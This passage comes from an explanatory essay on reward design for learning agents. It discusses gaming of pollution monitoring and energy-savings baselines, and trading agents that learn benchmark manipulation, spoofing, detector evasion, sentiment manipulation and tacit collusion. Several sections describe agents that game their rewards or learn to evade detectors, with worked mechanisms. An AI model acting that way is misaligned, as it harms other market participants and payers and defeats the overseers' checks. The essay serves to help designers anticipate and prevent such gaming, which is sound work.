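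A model can also start making many broken calls even when nothing is discarded. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) at first answered each malformed tool call with an error message and let the model continue. After about 40 training steps, a small model often produced so many malformed calls that training crashed. The researchers then ended any attempt at its first malformed call and scored that attempt as a violation, which is close to Cursor's remedy.

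### Pollution on days when nobody measures

Readings can be missing by design. Many US air-pollution monitors catch particles on a filter that someone has to collect and take to a laboratory, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure only one day in six. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this schedule costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. It publishes the measuring days in advance.

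Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. On average, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on measuring days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit and almost zero when its air had been clean.

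Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, so it can't easily explain the pattern. Sites that measured every day showed no gap, and at sites that measured every sixth day, the gap vanished once their monitors were retired. Zou's comparison of retired monitors also suggests that polluters emitted less on measuring days and did not emit more on other days to compensate.

It is less clear who coordinated this. The penalties for dirty air fall on counties and states as well as factories, and local governments were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on measuring days. Those warnings ask residents to drive less and pollute less in other ways. They are useful, but because they were issued more often on measuring days, they improved the recorded air quality more than the actual air quality.

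None of this involved a false instrument reading. An AI agent controlling a plant could learn the same pattern from inspections on a fixed schedule. Random checks would prevent that as long as the agent can't predict them. The EPA considered random measuring days too costly to administer, but a computer can pick random times at almost no cost.

Local governments also run many of the monitors and can switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether shutdowns coincided with the governments' own forecasts of bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas that shut down suspiciously often when bad air was forecast. This statistical test can't establish why any particular monitor stopped. Hot weather, for instance, might both raise pollution and break equipment.

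### Replacing missing readings with high ones

US power plants measure their own emissions with instruments in the chimney, and these instruments sometimes fail. If an hour without data counted as an hour without pollution, owners would benefit from broken monitors. Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations therefore requires them to fill each gap with a number that becomes less favourable to them as the record becomes less complete. The table gives the procedure for sulphur dioxide from *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

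| Share of hours with valid data | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
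| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Same |

For the long gaps in the first two rows, the owner has to use the average of the neighbouring hours instead if that is higher. The substitute has to be unfavourable to the owner, which doesn't always mean high. For oxygen readings used to calculate how much fuel a plant burned, the rule requires low values, since less oxygen left in the exhaust implies more fuel burned.

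The same idea works for a cooling plant. Suppose the plant uses 10,000 kWh in a day, and its meter goes silent for the two hottest hours, when the plant uses 1,440 kWh. A program that treats the gap as zero credits the agent with 1,440 kWh of savings that never happened. If the program fills the gap with the average of the day's other readings, it adds back 778 kWh, and the agent still gets credit for 662 kWh. But if the 95th percentile of the past month's five-minute readings is 62 kWh, using that figure for each missing reading adds 1,488 kWh, so the agent's recorded use is 48 kWh higher than the plant's actual use.

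This removes the gain from most but not all outages. An agent that could block the meter's readings only in the worst 5% of intervals would still gain, since real use in those intervals is above the 95th percentile. Under the regulation, owners with good records could also hide a few dirty hours between two clean ones and report the average of the clean ones. The thresholds limit how often this works. To stay in the top row, an owner can lose only 50 hours in every 1,000, and repeated outages soon lead to the harsher substitutes.

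The drawback is that the penalty also applies to accidental failures. A power company can respond to the rule by buying a better monitor, but a learning agent usually can't. If a meter happens to fail whenever a certain pump runs, the penalty will teach the agent to avoid that pump, even if it is the most efficient one.

### Inflating the baseline

When an operator rewards an agent for savings, the agent's score is the baseline minus the measured use, so the agent can increase its score by raising the baseline or by lowering the measured use. Suppose the operator of the cooling plant sets the baseline by averaging ten days of electricity use while the agent is already in charge. The plant needs 10,000 kWh a day, but the agent runs pumps and chillers needlessly and uses 11,000, wasting 10,000 kWh over the ten days. Afterwards the agent runs the plant well and uses 9,100 kWh a day. Its daily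 credit is 1,900 kWh instead of 900, so after ten days the extra credit equals the waste, and any further extra credit is a net gain for the agent.

The payback time is ten days whether the agent wastes 100 kWh a day or 5,000, because each extra kilowatt-hour per day uses ten kilowatt-hours during the baseline period and earns back one a day afterwards. This calculation applies to someone who pays the electricity bill. An agent whose reward starts only after the baseline period loses nothing by wasting electricity.

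One possible fix is to score every day against a rolling baseline, the average of the previous ten days. Using an extra kilowatt-hour today then lowers today's score by one and raises each of the next ten days' scores by a tenth, so the net effect is zero. However, the reward for real savings also fades. An agent that permanently cuts daily use from 10,000 to 9,100 kWh scores 900 on the first day, 810 on the second and nothing from the eleventh day on. Programmes that pay for savings therefore tend to leave the paid days out of the baseline, and some have lost a lot of money this way.

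Electricity grid operators run such programmes, called demand response, which pay large customers to use less power when demand is high. In 2007 a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, joined one run by ISO New England, the region's grid operator. The mill used about 95 megawatts (MW) and normally generated nearly all of it on site. ISO New England set the mill's baseline from the power the mill drew from the grid over five business days. During those days the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 MW and bought the difference, according to *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets. The mill expected to spend an extra $120,000 and to earn it back within a week.

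The mill then turned its generator back up, and its normal operation looked like a large reduction. The grid operator updated the baseline daily, which should have corrected it, but the rules skipped any day on which the operator had accepted the customer's offer to cut demand. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) explains that the mill offered reductions almost every weekday at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The grid operator nearly always accepted, which kept the inflated baseline in place for about six months.

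Electricity customers paid about $3.3 million for reductions that never happened. The mill received $2.8 million of that, about 24 times its expected outlay. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Bangor Daily News' *Rumford mill, Portland company also face multimillion dollar FERC fines* (2012) reports that the mill's consultants denied wrongdoing and said they had followed the programme's guidelines and given the same advice that dozens of other participants had received. FERC rejected that defence and fined the consultant who proposed the plan $1.25 million. If the consultants were right about the other participants, that would still concern anyone designing a reward, because it would mean that the formula encouraged the behaviour.

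A later and much larger case involved Linde, an industrial gas company, which runs a plant in Indiana that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon and can draw up to 330 MW. Its grid operator set the baseline from unpaid days within the previous 45. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde worked out that seven days of heavy use would set the baseline for the next 38 paid days, and it planned its production around that cycle. From 2020 it also ran some equipment solely to use more electricity, and vented the gases produced into the air.

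Between 2017 and 2022 the scheme brought in $48.5 million for Linde and $7.7 million for the utility that handled its offers. Both agreed to return the money, and Linde paid a $10.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying the violations. If a company keeps the $48.5 million when it isn't caught, and has to repay it plus that penalty when it is, it would lose money on average only if the chance of getting caught were above 82%, leaving out legal fees and damage to its reputation. The penalty at the Rumford mill was an even weaker deterrent. FERC set it at $10 million, but the mill's owner was bankrupt, so the settlement came to only $200,000 more than the money the mill had to return.

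Shorter baseline periods don't solve the problem. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) analyses California's method, which averages a customer's power use over ten similar days, then adjusts the average based on use in the couple of hours before the event. The adjustment accounts for hot days, but it also lets a customer raise the baseline by wasting power for two hours. The customer pays the retail price for that power and earns the higher reward price on the inflated baseline. California caps the adjustment at 20%, and the paper predicts that customers will inflate their baselines up to the cap. It proposes that customers report their own baselines, under payment rules that make exaggeration unprofitable.

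### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Carbon markets have had a version of this problem, where the seller could raise the baseline by making more of the pollutant. Factories that produce the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas about 12,000 times as potent as carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a factory could earn credits for destroying the gas instead of releasing it. If it made an extra tonne and burned it, the accounts could show an extra tonne of emissions prevented.

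Destroying HFC-23 was very profitable. It cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for as much as €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

In a 2015 paper, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian plants' production of waste HFC-23 and of another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The extra gas did little direct harm if the plants really destroyed it, but the credits did damage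 by allowing their buyers to emit more.

Production might have risen for other reasons, such as higher demand for refrigerant. But *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants in a sister scheme for developing countries produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it, which makes such explanations less convincing.

In a study reported by Carbon Pulse, the research institute Resources for the Future was less critical of that scheme. Some factories had raised production in 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines, and later received too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have roughly cancelled out. That matters for the climate, but it wouldn't help someone training an agent, because the factories that inflated their baselines still did better than those that didn't, and training would reinforce what they did.

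An operator could recreate the problem by rewarding an agent for recovering waste heat from a building's chillers, because running the chillers inefficiently produces more waste heat to recover.

### Fairer comparisons

The simplest protection is to leave the baseline out of the reward. The agent in the DeepMind–Trane trials trained on raw energy use, so inflating a baseline could not have raised its reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline changes every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which settings score best. To remove the effect of weather, an operator can subtract a forecast that depends only on things the agent can't change, such as the outdoor temperature and the day of the week.

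The operator still needs a baseline to judge the agent's performance. Luo and colleagues measured theirs by alternating daily between the agent and the old controller. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation gives each controller one Monday, one Tuesday and so on every two weeks. They also grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

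Without that sorting, a difference in weather can look like a saving. Suppose both controllers use 300 kilowatts in mild hours and 500 in hot ones. If 60% of the agent's hours are mild but only 40% of the old controller's are, the agent averages 380 kilowatts and the old controller 420, so the agent appears to save 9.5%. Comparing mild hours with mild hours and hot hours with hot hours gives the correct saving, which is zero.

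Luo and colleagues also dropped the first two hours of data after each handover, because a building's temperature still depends on how the previous controller ran it. If the agent let the building warm up just before midnight, the old controller would have to cool it down again. Shifting 300 kWh across the handover would make the agent's day look 300 kWh better and the old controller's day 300 kWh worse, a false saving of 600 kWh. Dropping the two hours of recovery removes the old controller's extra 300 kWh, but the agent still gets credit for the cooling it skipped. The agent in the trials had no reason to do this, as it planned only 15 minutes ahead and its reward included no comparison with the old controller. If an agent planned further ahead, it would be wise to drop some hours before the handover as well, or to penalize the agent for the condition in which it leaves the building.

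A regular schedule also lets an agent predict the handover, just as counties knew from the EPA's calendar when to expect a measurement. Picking the controller at random for each block of time prevents this, provided the agent doesn't learn the result early. Technology companies call such a trial a switchback experiment and use it when treating one customer affects others. When a ride-hailing company tests a new pricing rule, for example, drivers are still in the places where the old rule sent them.

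*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a way to handle these leftovers. The analyst joins neighbouring blocks into longer sections before looking at the assignments, then keeps only the sections that had the same treatment throughout and ignores the first part of each. This limits the leftovers but discards much of the data. With daily random assignment for 90 days, there are 45 two-day sections, and only about half will have the same controller on both days.

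Fixed baselines need no switching. An operator can calculate one from records made before the agent was installed, so the agent can't alter it as long as nobody can edit the records. But the plant can change after that. If a technician cleans the chillers and cuts energy use by 300 kWh a day, the agent gets credit for the cleaning. The operator can correct for such changes with a model of the building, but *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) warns that even the best models often err by 15% or more, which exceeds either of the savings in the DeepMind–Trane trials.

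The same paper compared 12 field studies of heating and cooling control. Average savings were 15% in whole-building studies that compared two measured controllers, 26% in whole-building studies with a simulated baseline, and 36% in studies that covered only part of a building. The larger savings came from the weaker methods, which is suspicious, but 12 studies with different equipment and climates can't show that the methods caused the difference.

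Studies of part of a building can overestimate savings because heat flows in from the rest of the building. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated five cold days in a two-zone building where a new controller ran only one zone. The controller let its zone get cooler, which cut that zone's heating cost by $1.83. But heat then flowed in from the other zone through the interior walls, adding $1.21 to the other zone's heating cost. The whole building saved $0.62, about a third of the savings measured in the controlled zone alone.

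The size of the error depends on the walls. If prices change slowly, the ratio of the false part of the saving to the true part is

$$\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures how easily heat passes between the two zones and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it passes between the controlled zone and the outdoors. In the simulated building the ratio is 2. For a room with no outside wall, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the whole saving is fictitious, because every bit of heat the room does without comes from its neighbours. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 field trials in commercial buildings, of which 46 controlled only part of the building. None of those 46 explicitly corrected for this.

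This is a serious problem for control groups. An operator might let the agent run the third floor and leave the fourth floor under the old controller, to estimate how the weather alone would have affected heat use. But if the agent draws heat from the fourth floor, the third floor's use falls and the fourth floor's rises, so the comparison counts the same heat twice as a saving. Using a separate building as the control avoids this problem, though its tenants and equipment will be different. With enough buildings, the operator can randomly choose which ones get the agent, so that those differences tend to average out.

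## Trading profit as reward: prices the agent can move

The value of a trading account depends on market prices, and the agent's own orders move those prices. In other respects, trading profit seems easier to measure than energy savings. It is measured against the previous day's recorded account balance, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened without the agent, and the figures come from a broker rather than a meter that might drift.

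### Recorded prices don't respond

The cheapest way to train a trading agent is to replay historical prices. At each step, the agent places an imaginary order, and the program calculates the agent's profit from the prices that came next. Those prices are the same whether the agent buys one share or a million.

On a real exchange, a purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the next unit costs more. Other traders may also raise their prices because they suspect the buyer knows something. This is called price impact. In the simplest model, buying $q$ units raises the price by $\lambda q$ and selling them lowers it by the same amount, where $\lambda$ is the impact per unit. The price climbs steadily during the purchase, so the buyer pays an average of $\lambda q/2$ per unit above the starting price, or $\lambda q^2/2$ extra in total.

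Suppose the price is \$100 and $\lambda$ is \$0.01. Buying 100 units costs an extra \$50, and buying 1,000 costs an extra \$5,000. Abbade and Costa (2026) warn in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* that most open-source trading simulators assume negligible or fixed trading costs. The fixed rate in their comparison is 0.1%, or only \$10 and \$100 for these two orders. An agent trained with that charge could learn to trade in sizes that lose money on a real exchange.

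An agent trained on recorded prices also can't learn to manipulate them, because they don't respond to its orders. Its good behaviour on historical data is therefore no evidence of what it will learn once its orders move the market.

### A gain on paper

Suppose the agent already holds 1,000 units at \$100 and its reward is the daily change in the account's market value. It buys 100 more, which raises the price to \$101. The new units cost an average of \$100.50, so they gain \$50, and the original 1,000 units gain \$1,000. The agent records a profit of \$1,050 that comes entirely from its own purchase. If the price then falls back to \$100, the agent has lost \$50 overall.

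If the price doesn't fall back, the agent has a reason to buy again. Buying another 100 units earns it \$1,150, because the price increase now applies to more units. Selling 100 units instead would push the price back down and cost it \$1,050. This reward therefore trains the agent to keep buying without ever selling, until it runs out of cash or the price collapses.

This is metric gaming, since \$101 really was the last traded price. The error is valuing all 1,100 units at \$101 when the agent couldn't sell them all at that price. Selling them all would push the price down from \$101 to \$90, so the agent would get an average of \$95.50 per unit, or \$105,050 in total. Subtracting the \$10,050 it paid for the extra units leaves \$95,000, exactly what it would have received by selling its original 1,000 units from a starting price of \$100. An operator can therefore remove the false gain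 by valuing holdings at what they would sell for, at least if the estimate of $\lambda$ is right.

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which both sides learn from paper values. One agent, the market maker, decides how strongly prices respond to trades, and the other decides how much to buy or sell. Both own some of the asset. In this model, each agent's expected gain in a round is the expected price rise times the number of units it holds, so a higher price benefits both even though one is selling to the other.

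The paper proves that simple learning rules reach strategies in finite time that keep pushing the price further above the level that outside news would justify. In the simulations, purchases became smaller but moved the price a lot, while sales stopped moving it. The two agents did not communicate. The incentive to push up the price disappears in markets where holdings add up to zero, such as prediction markets, because every bet on an outcome has a matching bet against it.

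Foscari and colleagues offer the model as a proof of concept. They deliberately left out the forces that would normally pull an inflated price back down, and they don't expect real prices to rise without limit. For an operator, the model suggests that a second learning agent on the other side of the trade may not correct the first one's inflated valuations.

### Moving a benchmark

An agent can make real money by moving a price if somebody else pays the agent according to that price. Many contracts settle on a financial benchmark, a published price or rate computed from trades or quotes. Zhang (2019) notes that the contracts settled on a benchmark often have a much larger volume than the trades used to calculate it. A trader can then lose a little on trades that move the benchmark and gain much more on the contracts.

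Suppose the agent holds contracts that pay it according to the price of $H$ units. It buys $q$ units just before the benchmark is set, which raises the benchmark by $\lambda q$, and the price reverts afterwards. Its net gain is

$$\lambda H q - \frac{\lambda q^2}{2}$$

The first term is the extra payment on the contracts, and the second is the loss on the units the agent bought. The net gain is largest when $q = H$. With $H = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the agent gains \$10,000 on the contracts and loses \$5,000 on the units, so it nets \$5,000 before fees and penalties.

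That trade would move the price by 10%, and somebody would probably notice. Buying only 100 units would move the price by 1%, gaining \$1,000 on the contracts and losing \$50 on the units. The first few units are the most profitable, so a cautious manipulator can make money with trades that look ordinary. The largest possible gain is $\lambda H^2/2$, so doubling the number of contracts quadruples it.

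The bets on the Paris thermometer had the same structure. The benchmark was a sensor reading, and moving it presumably took a few minutes of warm air.

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates such a market. It starts with LIBOR, an interest rate that supported more than \$300 trillion of loans. Banks themselves reported the figures used to calculate the rate, and courts have convicted several parties of manipulating it. Reformers wanted benchmarks based on actual trades, which are harder to fake, but a trader can still move these benchmarks by trading, as the formula shows.

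In the simulation, ten ordinary traders and one manipulator traded a single security, one unit at a time, over 10,000 time steps. The benchmark was the average price of all trades, a measure that earlier research had found fairly robust. No trader could hold more than 10 units of the security, but the manipulator's outside contracts covered 40 units. The security's true value varied around 100,000, and the manipulator could shift its offers by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that would make its contracts more valuable.

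The researchers looked for equilibria, in which no trader could do better by switching to another of the available strategies. Every market they explored had at least one equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500. This was not the largest shift available, as one would expect if trading losses grow faster than the benefit. The manipulator lost money on its trades but made more than that on its contracts. The ordinary traders also gained, because the manipulator offered them better prices than the security's value justified. Outsiders who held the other side of the contracts, and never traded in this market, lost money.

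The 2019 manipulator followed hand-written rules. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning and likewise reported that benchmark gains outweighed trading losses.

Unlike the paper gain, this reward is accurate, because the agent's owner does end up with more money. Better accounting therefore won't reveal a problem, and the owner has less reason to look for one.

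### Learning to spoof

Traders can also mislead each other with orders that never lead to a trade. On most exchanges, a trader can post a limit order, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. Orders that have not yet been filled form the order book. If many more people are waiting to buy than to sell, other traders tend to expect the price to rise.

Spoofing exploits this. A spoofer who owns shares posts large buy orders slightly below the current price. Other traders see the apparent demand and bid the price up. The spoofer sells the shares at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

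*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) was among the first papers to model spoofing with reinforcement learning. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) asked whether an agent would discover spoofing while trying to make money. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who relied on their own estimates of the share's value, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. The learning agent could buy, sell, post or refresh a buy order below the current price, cancel its orders, or do nothing. None of these actions is improper by itself. The agent's reward was the money it made when it sold its shares, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange, so paper gains did not count.

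Byrd first trained a recogniser, a neural network that scores 20 consecutive actions from 0 to 1 for how much they look like spoofing. The training examples came from hand-written spoofers and ordinary simulated traders. On held-out examples, the network missed one spoofing sequence out of about 17,000 and raised 36 false alarms.

One learning agent could only buy, sell or do nothing, so it couldn't spoof. Another had the full set of actions. Two further versions had the full set but also received guidance from the recogniser. In the first, a high score reduced the reward for a profitable sale:

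$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $\Theta$ is the recogniser's score. A sale that made \$1,000 with a score of 0.8 would earn a reward of only 200. In the second, the program scored each possible next action before the agent chose, and made suspicious ones less likely.

| Agent | Average recogniser score | Agent's daily profit | Average daily result per order-book trader, excluding the fastest |
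|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | 0.000 | \$517 | −\$1,654 |
| Learner unable to spoof | 0.000 | \$405 | −\$1,776 |
| Learner with all actions | 0.755 | \$61,764 | −\$756,587 |
| Same, with reduced rewards | 0.072 | \$19,987 | −\$86,130 |
| Same, with suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | \$21,871 | −\$83,964 |

The unguided learner had found spoofing by itself. The table shows its profit with orders of 2,500 shares, and it made about twice as much with orders of 1,500. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks came from fake orders that other traders accepted before the agent could cancel them. The guided agents avoided those losses.

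Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. That conclusion is open to doubt, because the table shows that they still made about 50 times as much as the learner that couldn't spoof, and the average loss per order-book trader was also nearly 50 times as large. The extra actions may have allowed more profitable honest trading. But spoofing also hurts order-book traders, so the agents may instead have found a form of manipulation that the recogniser didn't detect.

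Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser can identify. In 2020 Wang and Wellman trained a spoofer and a detector against each other, and the spoofer learned to disguise its orders as legitimate trading, much as the apple-gathering agent learned to evade its tampering detector.

An agent can also create a false impression outside the exchange. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), the trading agent also controlled a language model that posted to a social media feed read by other simulated traders. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the mood of the posts.

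### When spoofing is the best strategy

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas) works out the conditions under which spoofing is the best strategy. Under those conditions, any algorithm that can find the best strategy will spoof. The agent in the paper is a market maker that offers to buy and sell shares and earns the spread, the gap between the two prices. It also incurs a penalty for holding too many or too few shares, because an unbalanced holding is risky.

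They measured the tilt of the order book by

$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}$$

where $V^b$ is the number of shares in orders at the best buying price and $V^a$ the number at the best selling price. With 500 shares on each side, the tilt is zero. A fake order to buy 1,500 more raises it to 0.6, well above the threshold of one third at which the researchers call a book "buy-heavy."

In Nasdaq data from April 2023, real traders' orders to buy Apple shares immediately arrived 0.525 times a second when the order book was buy-heavy and 0.060 times a second when it was sell-heavy. Someone selling Apple shares could therefore expect to find a buyer much sooner in a buy-heavy book. The difference was smaller for Microsoft, at 0.461 against 0.297.

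For every stock in the study, an optimal algorithm would spoof under some range of penalties for unbalanced holdings. Spoofing was more common when the penalty was low, since the main danger of a fake order is that somebody accepts it and leaves the agent with unwanted shares. It was less common when the spread was narrow. A designer could therefore switch spoofing on or off by changing the penalty, which seems to concern only risk. Two market makers learning at the same time could also learn to coordinate, each exploiting the false impression created by the other.

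The Nasdaq figures show that traders respond to the tilt of the order book, but most of that tilt comes from genuine orders. If traders can recognise fake orders, spoofing will work less well than the figures suggest. Cartea and colleagues partly address this by showing that their conditions still hold when a fake order only sometimes tilts the book.

### Can learning beat a fitted model?

A trader could also look for ways to manipulate prices by measuring price impact and calculating the best way to exploit it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compared that approach with reinforcement learning in a simulated market.

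The opportunity comes from how price impact grows with trade size. Suppose each unit bought raises the price by \$1, starting from \$100. Buying four units one at a time costs \$100.50, \$101.50, \$102.50 and \$103.50, or \$408 in total. If impact is proportional to size, selling all four together takes the price from \$104 back to \$100, at an average of \$102, and returns the same \$408. But in real markets, a trade four times as large usually moves the price less than four times as far. If selling four units moves the price only twice as far as selling one, the price falls to \$102 and the sale brings in about \$412, so the trader makes about \$4 by buying slowly and selling all at once.

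In the paper's model, a trade of size $v$ has a lasting effect on the price of $\theta |v|^{\delta}$, upward for a purchase and downward for a sale. An exponent $\delta$ of 1 would make this effect proportional to the trade's size, but the researchers used 0.1, so large trades move the price only slightly more than small ones. Each trade also has a temporary cost that grows with the square of its size. The trader has 21 steps and must begin and end with no shares, so it can't profit just by holding an asset that rises.

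The learning agent received only the step number, its holding and the price as inputs, and trained on 500 simulated runs. The rival method had a big advantage because it used the correct formula and only had to estimate its parameters, from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The researchers tested the resulting strategies on 1,000 new runs. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of a currency unit at three levels of volatility (how much prices move at random).

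| Method | Volatility 0.0020 | Volatility 0.0030 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy found with the true parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Formula fitted to 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Formula fitted to 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 runs | 5 | 5 | 11 |

With equal amounts of data, reinforcement learning did better than the fitted formula at every level. At the middle level, it also beat the formula fitted to ten times as much data. The exponent was particularly hard to estimate from noisy prices. At the middle level, 500 orders gave an estimate of 0.79 when the true value was 0.1.

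The highest volatility is the realistic one, based on Microsoft's share price. At that volatility, the learning agent's average profit of 11 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The strategy could still have value, since even the strategy that used the true parameters failed the same test. If the average and spread of results stayed the same, nearly 6,000 runs would be enough to confirm a profit. A firm that trades all day might complete that many, but the market might have changed by then.

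A more basic reason for caution about the word "discover" is that the reward itself encouraged buying. At each step, it was the price multiplied by the number of shares bought, minus a trading cost. The agent then had to sell everything at the last step. This set-up would tend to produce steady buying followed by one large sale, which is also the profitable manipulation. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term in the reward, the agent sold first instead, which is equally profitable in this model. Training did teach the agent to trade in smaller amounts, but the experiment is weaker evidence of independent discovery than Byrd's, where the reward was realised profit.

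Other designs differed in how much help they gave the agent. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that a 2016 version of the Martínez-Miranda study supplied ready-made manipulative actions, so the agent only learned when to use them. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a form of artificial evolution, which found a way to drive up prices by trading against simulated trend followers.

### Collusion without communication

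The agents described so far made money by misleading other traders. Agents can also profit by competing less with one another, and they can learn to do this without exchanging messages.

Suppose two traders both know that an asset selling for \$100 is worth \$110. With $\lambda = 0.01$, and everyone paying the final price, each trader's profit per unit is \$10 minus one cent for every unit the two buy in total. If each maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, both buy about 333 units and make \$1,111. If both buy only 250, they make \$1,250 each. But either one could then buy 375 and make \$1,406, leaving the other with \$938.

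Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, examined whether learning agents can sustain this kind of restraint. Their simulated market contained several well-informed traders, each controlled by a separate Q-learning algorithm, along with uninformed traders and a market maker. The algorithms knew nothing about one another. Each saw the previous price and the asset's previous and current true values, and learned how much to trade. They earned profits above the competitive level under a wide range of conditions, and did so in two ways.

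In the first, the price shows whether either trader has cheated. In the example above, it rises by \$5 when both traders hold back and by \$6.25 when one of them cheats. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. An algorithm that cheats therefore faces tougher competition in the next round, which acts as a punishment even though nobody designed it that way.

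The algorithms reached this pattern in stages. Early in training they traded at random, and aggressive trading was profitable against random opponents. Once they all traded aggressively, those profits fell. Through occasional experiments, they then learned that cautious trading was more profitable after a moderate price movement. Cautious trading produces another moderate movement, so the pattern sustained itself.

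This works only when prices are informative. If random trading by others moves the price by several dollars a round, a rise of \$6.25 is weak evidence that anyone cheated. The algorithms still colluded in such markets, because of a flaw in how they learned.

Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8. After a run of bad luck, an algorithm may estimate that aggressive trading earns only 7. It switches to cautious trading and rarely tries the other option again, so the estimate stays at 7. A run of good luck has a less lasting effect, because an algorithm that overrates aggressive trading keeps doing it and soon corrects the estimate. Over time, the algorithms therefore tend to drop aggressive trading even when it would earn more. When all of them make this mistake, they all earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial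 stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence."

The second mechanism is more surprising, but it may also depend more on the algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimate only for the action it just took. A trader that could work out what its other options would have earned would be less likely to keep a wrong estimate. More capable agents might therefore avoid this error while finding it easier to collude through the first mechanism.

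### Evidence from live markets

These experiments all used simulated or mathematical markets, and some of the simulated traders were unrealistically easy to exploit. When the unguided agent traded in Byrd's market, the typical order-book trader lost about \$757,000 a day, mostly to the 1,000 traders who relied on their own estimates, but never changed its strategy. A real firm would stop trading or look for the cause, which would make spoofing less profitable and might keep an agent from learning it.

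The evidence from live markets is less direct. People certainly make money from spoofing. Using records that identified individual traders, Lee, Eom and Park found in 2013 that it earned substantial extra profits on the Korea Exchange. In 2020 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, including a record settlement of \$920 million. The Nasdaq data from Cartea and colleagues show that conditions there favour spoofing, but not that a learning algorithm has done it.

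Learning agents have also begun to trade on real exchanges. Dou and colleagues note that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI. Foscari and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and Zhang as evidence from real-world data that trading algorithms can amplify small pricing errors into bubbles. Such bubbles would be a serious distortion, but they can form without any agent having learned to manipulate prices.

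Outsiders would have trouble spotting learned spoofing even if it were common, because public market data are anonymous and don't link a cancelled order to the trader who profited from it. Exchanges and regulators can see more, but they would still have to establish whether a person programmed the behaviour or an algorithm learned it.

### Laws that depend on intent

That distinction matters because US law defines spoofing by what the trader meant to do. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to the CFTC's guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing. As Byrd points out, a firm may therefore not have broken this rule if its agent learned to spoof without anyone intending it.

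The definition of spoofing includes intent because honest traders also cancel orders whenever prices change, and a ban on cancelling would make it dangerous to post any order. Byrd illustrates the problem by listing the same eight buying, selling and cancelling actions in two different sequences, only one of which amounts to spoofing.

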